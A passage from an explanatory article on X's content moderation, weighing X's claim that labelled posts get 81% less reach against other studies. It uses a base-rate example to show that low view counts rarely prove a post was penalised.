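The study can't prove that either factor caused the gains. Musk may have replied to accounts that were already doing well, and the agitation ratings came from an AI model that agreed only fairly well with a human rater. The regression explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts, so these characteristics together could not explain with much confidence why a particular account had lost reach.

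### Why low reach doesn't prove a penalty

X has given one figure for how much its labels reduce reach. In July 2023 it said it had labelled more than 700,000 posts for hateful conduct, and that they got 81% less reach than "healthy" posts. An outside analysis by the firm Sprinklr found that toxic posts got a third as many views as others in early 2023. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026), a review of the data on X's moderation, considers the two results roughly consistent.

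Other results suggest the opposite. A study by Hickey and colleagues, which Stray discusses, found that hate posts rose by about 50% after Musk's takeover and likes on them rose by 70%. Likes per post therefore rose by about 13% (1.7 ÷ 1.5 = 1.13), when a working policy of reducing the posts' reach should have lowered them. The studies cover different periods and define hate differently, so they could both be right. Stray concludes that only X has the full data on views needed to settle the question, and X hasn't published them consistently.

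The 81% figure also doesn't isolate the effect of a label. X compared labelled posts with other posts, and some of the labelled ones would have done badly anyway because readers disliked them or their authors had few followers. A better test would randomly leave some posts that qualify for a label unrestricted and compare them with the restricted ones.

Even if labels did cut reach by 81%, a fall of that size would not show that a post had one. Suppose an author writes 1,000 posts and X labels ten of them. Nine of the ten then fall at least 80% below the author's usual reach. Of the 990 unlabelled posts, 5% fall just as far for ordinary reasons, such as bad timing or a dull subject, which is about 50 posts. The chance that a post with such a fall has a label is:

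9 ÷ (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

These numbers are invented, but whenever penalties are rare and ordinary failures are common, most posts with very low reach will not have been penalised. A search by name, which revealed Mekić's restriction, is a better check than view counts.
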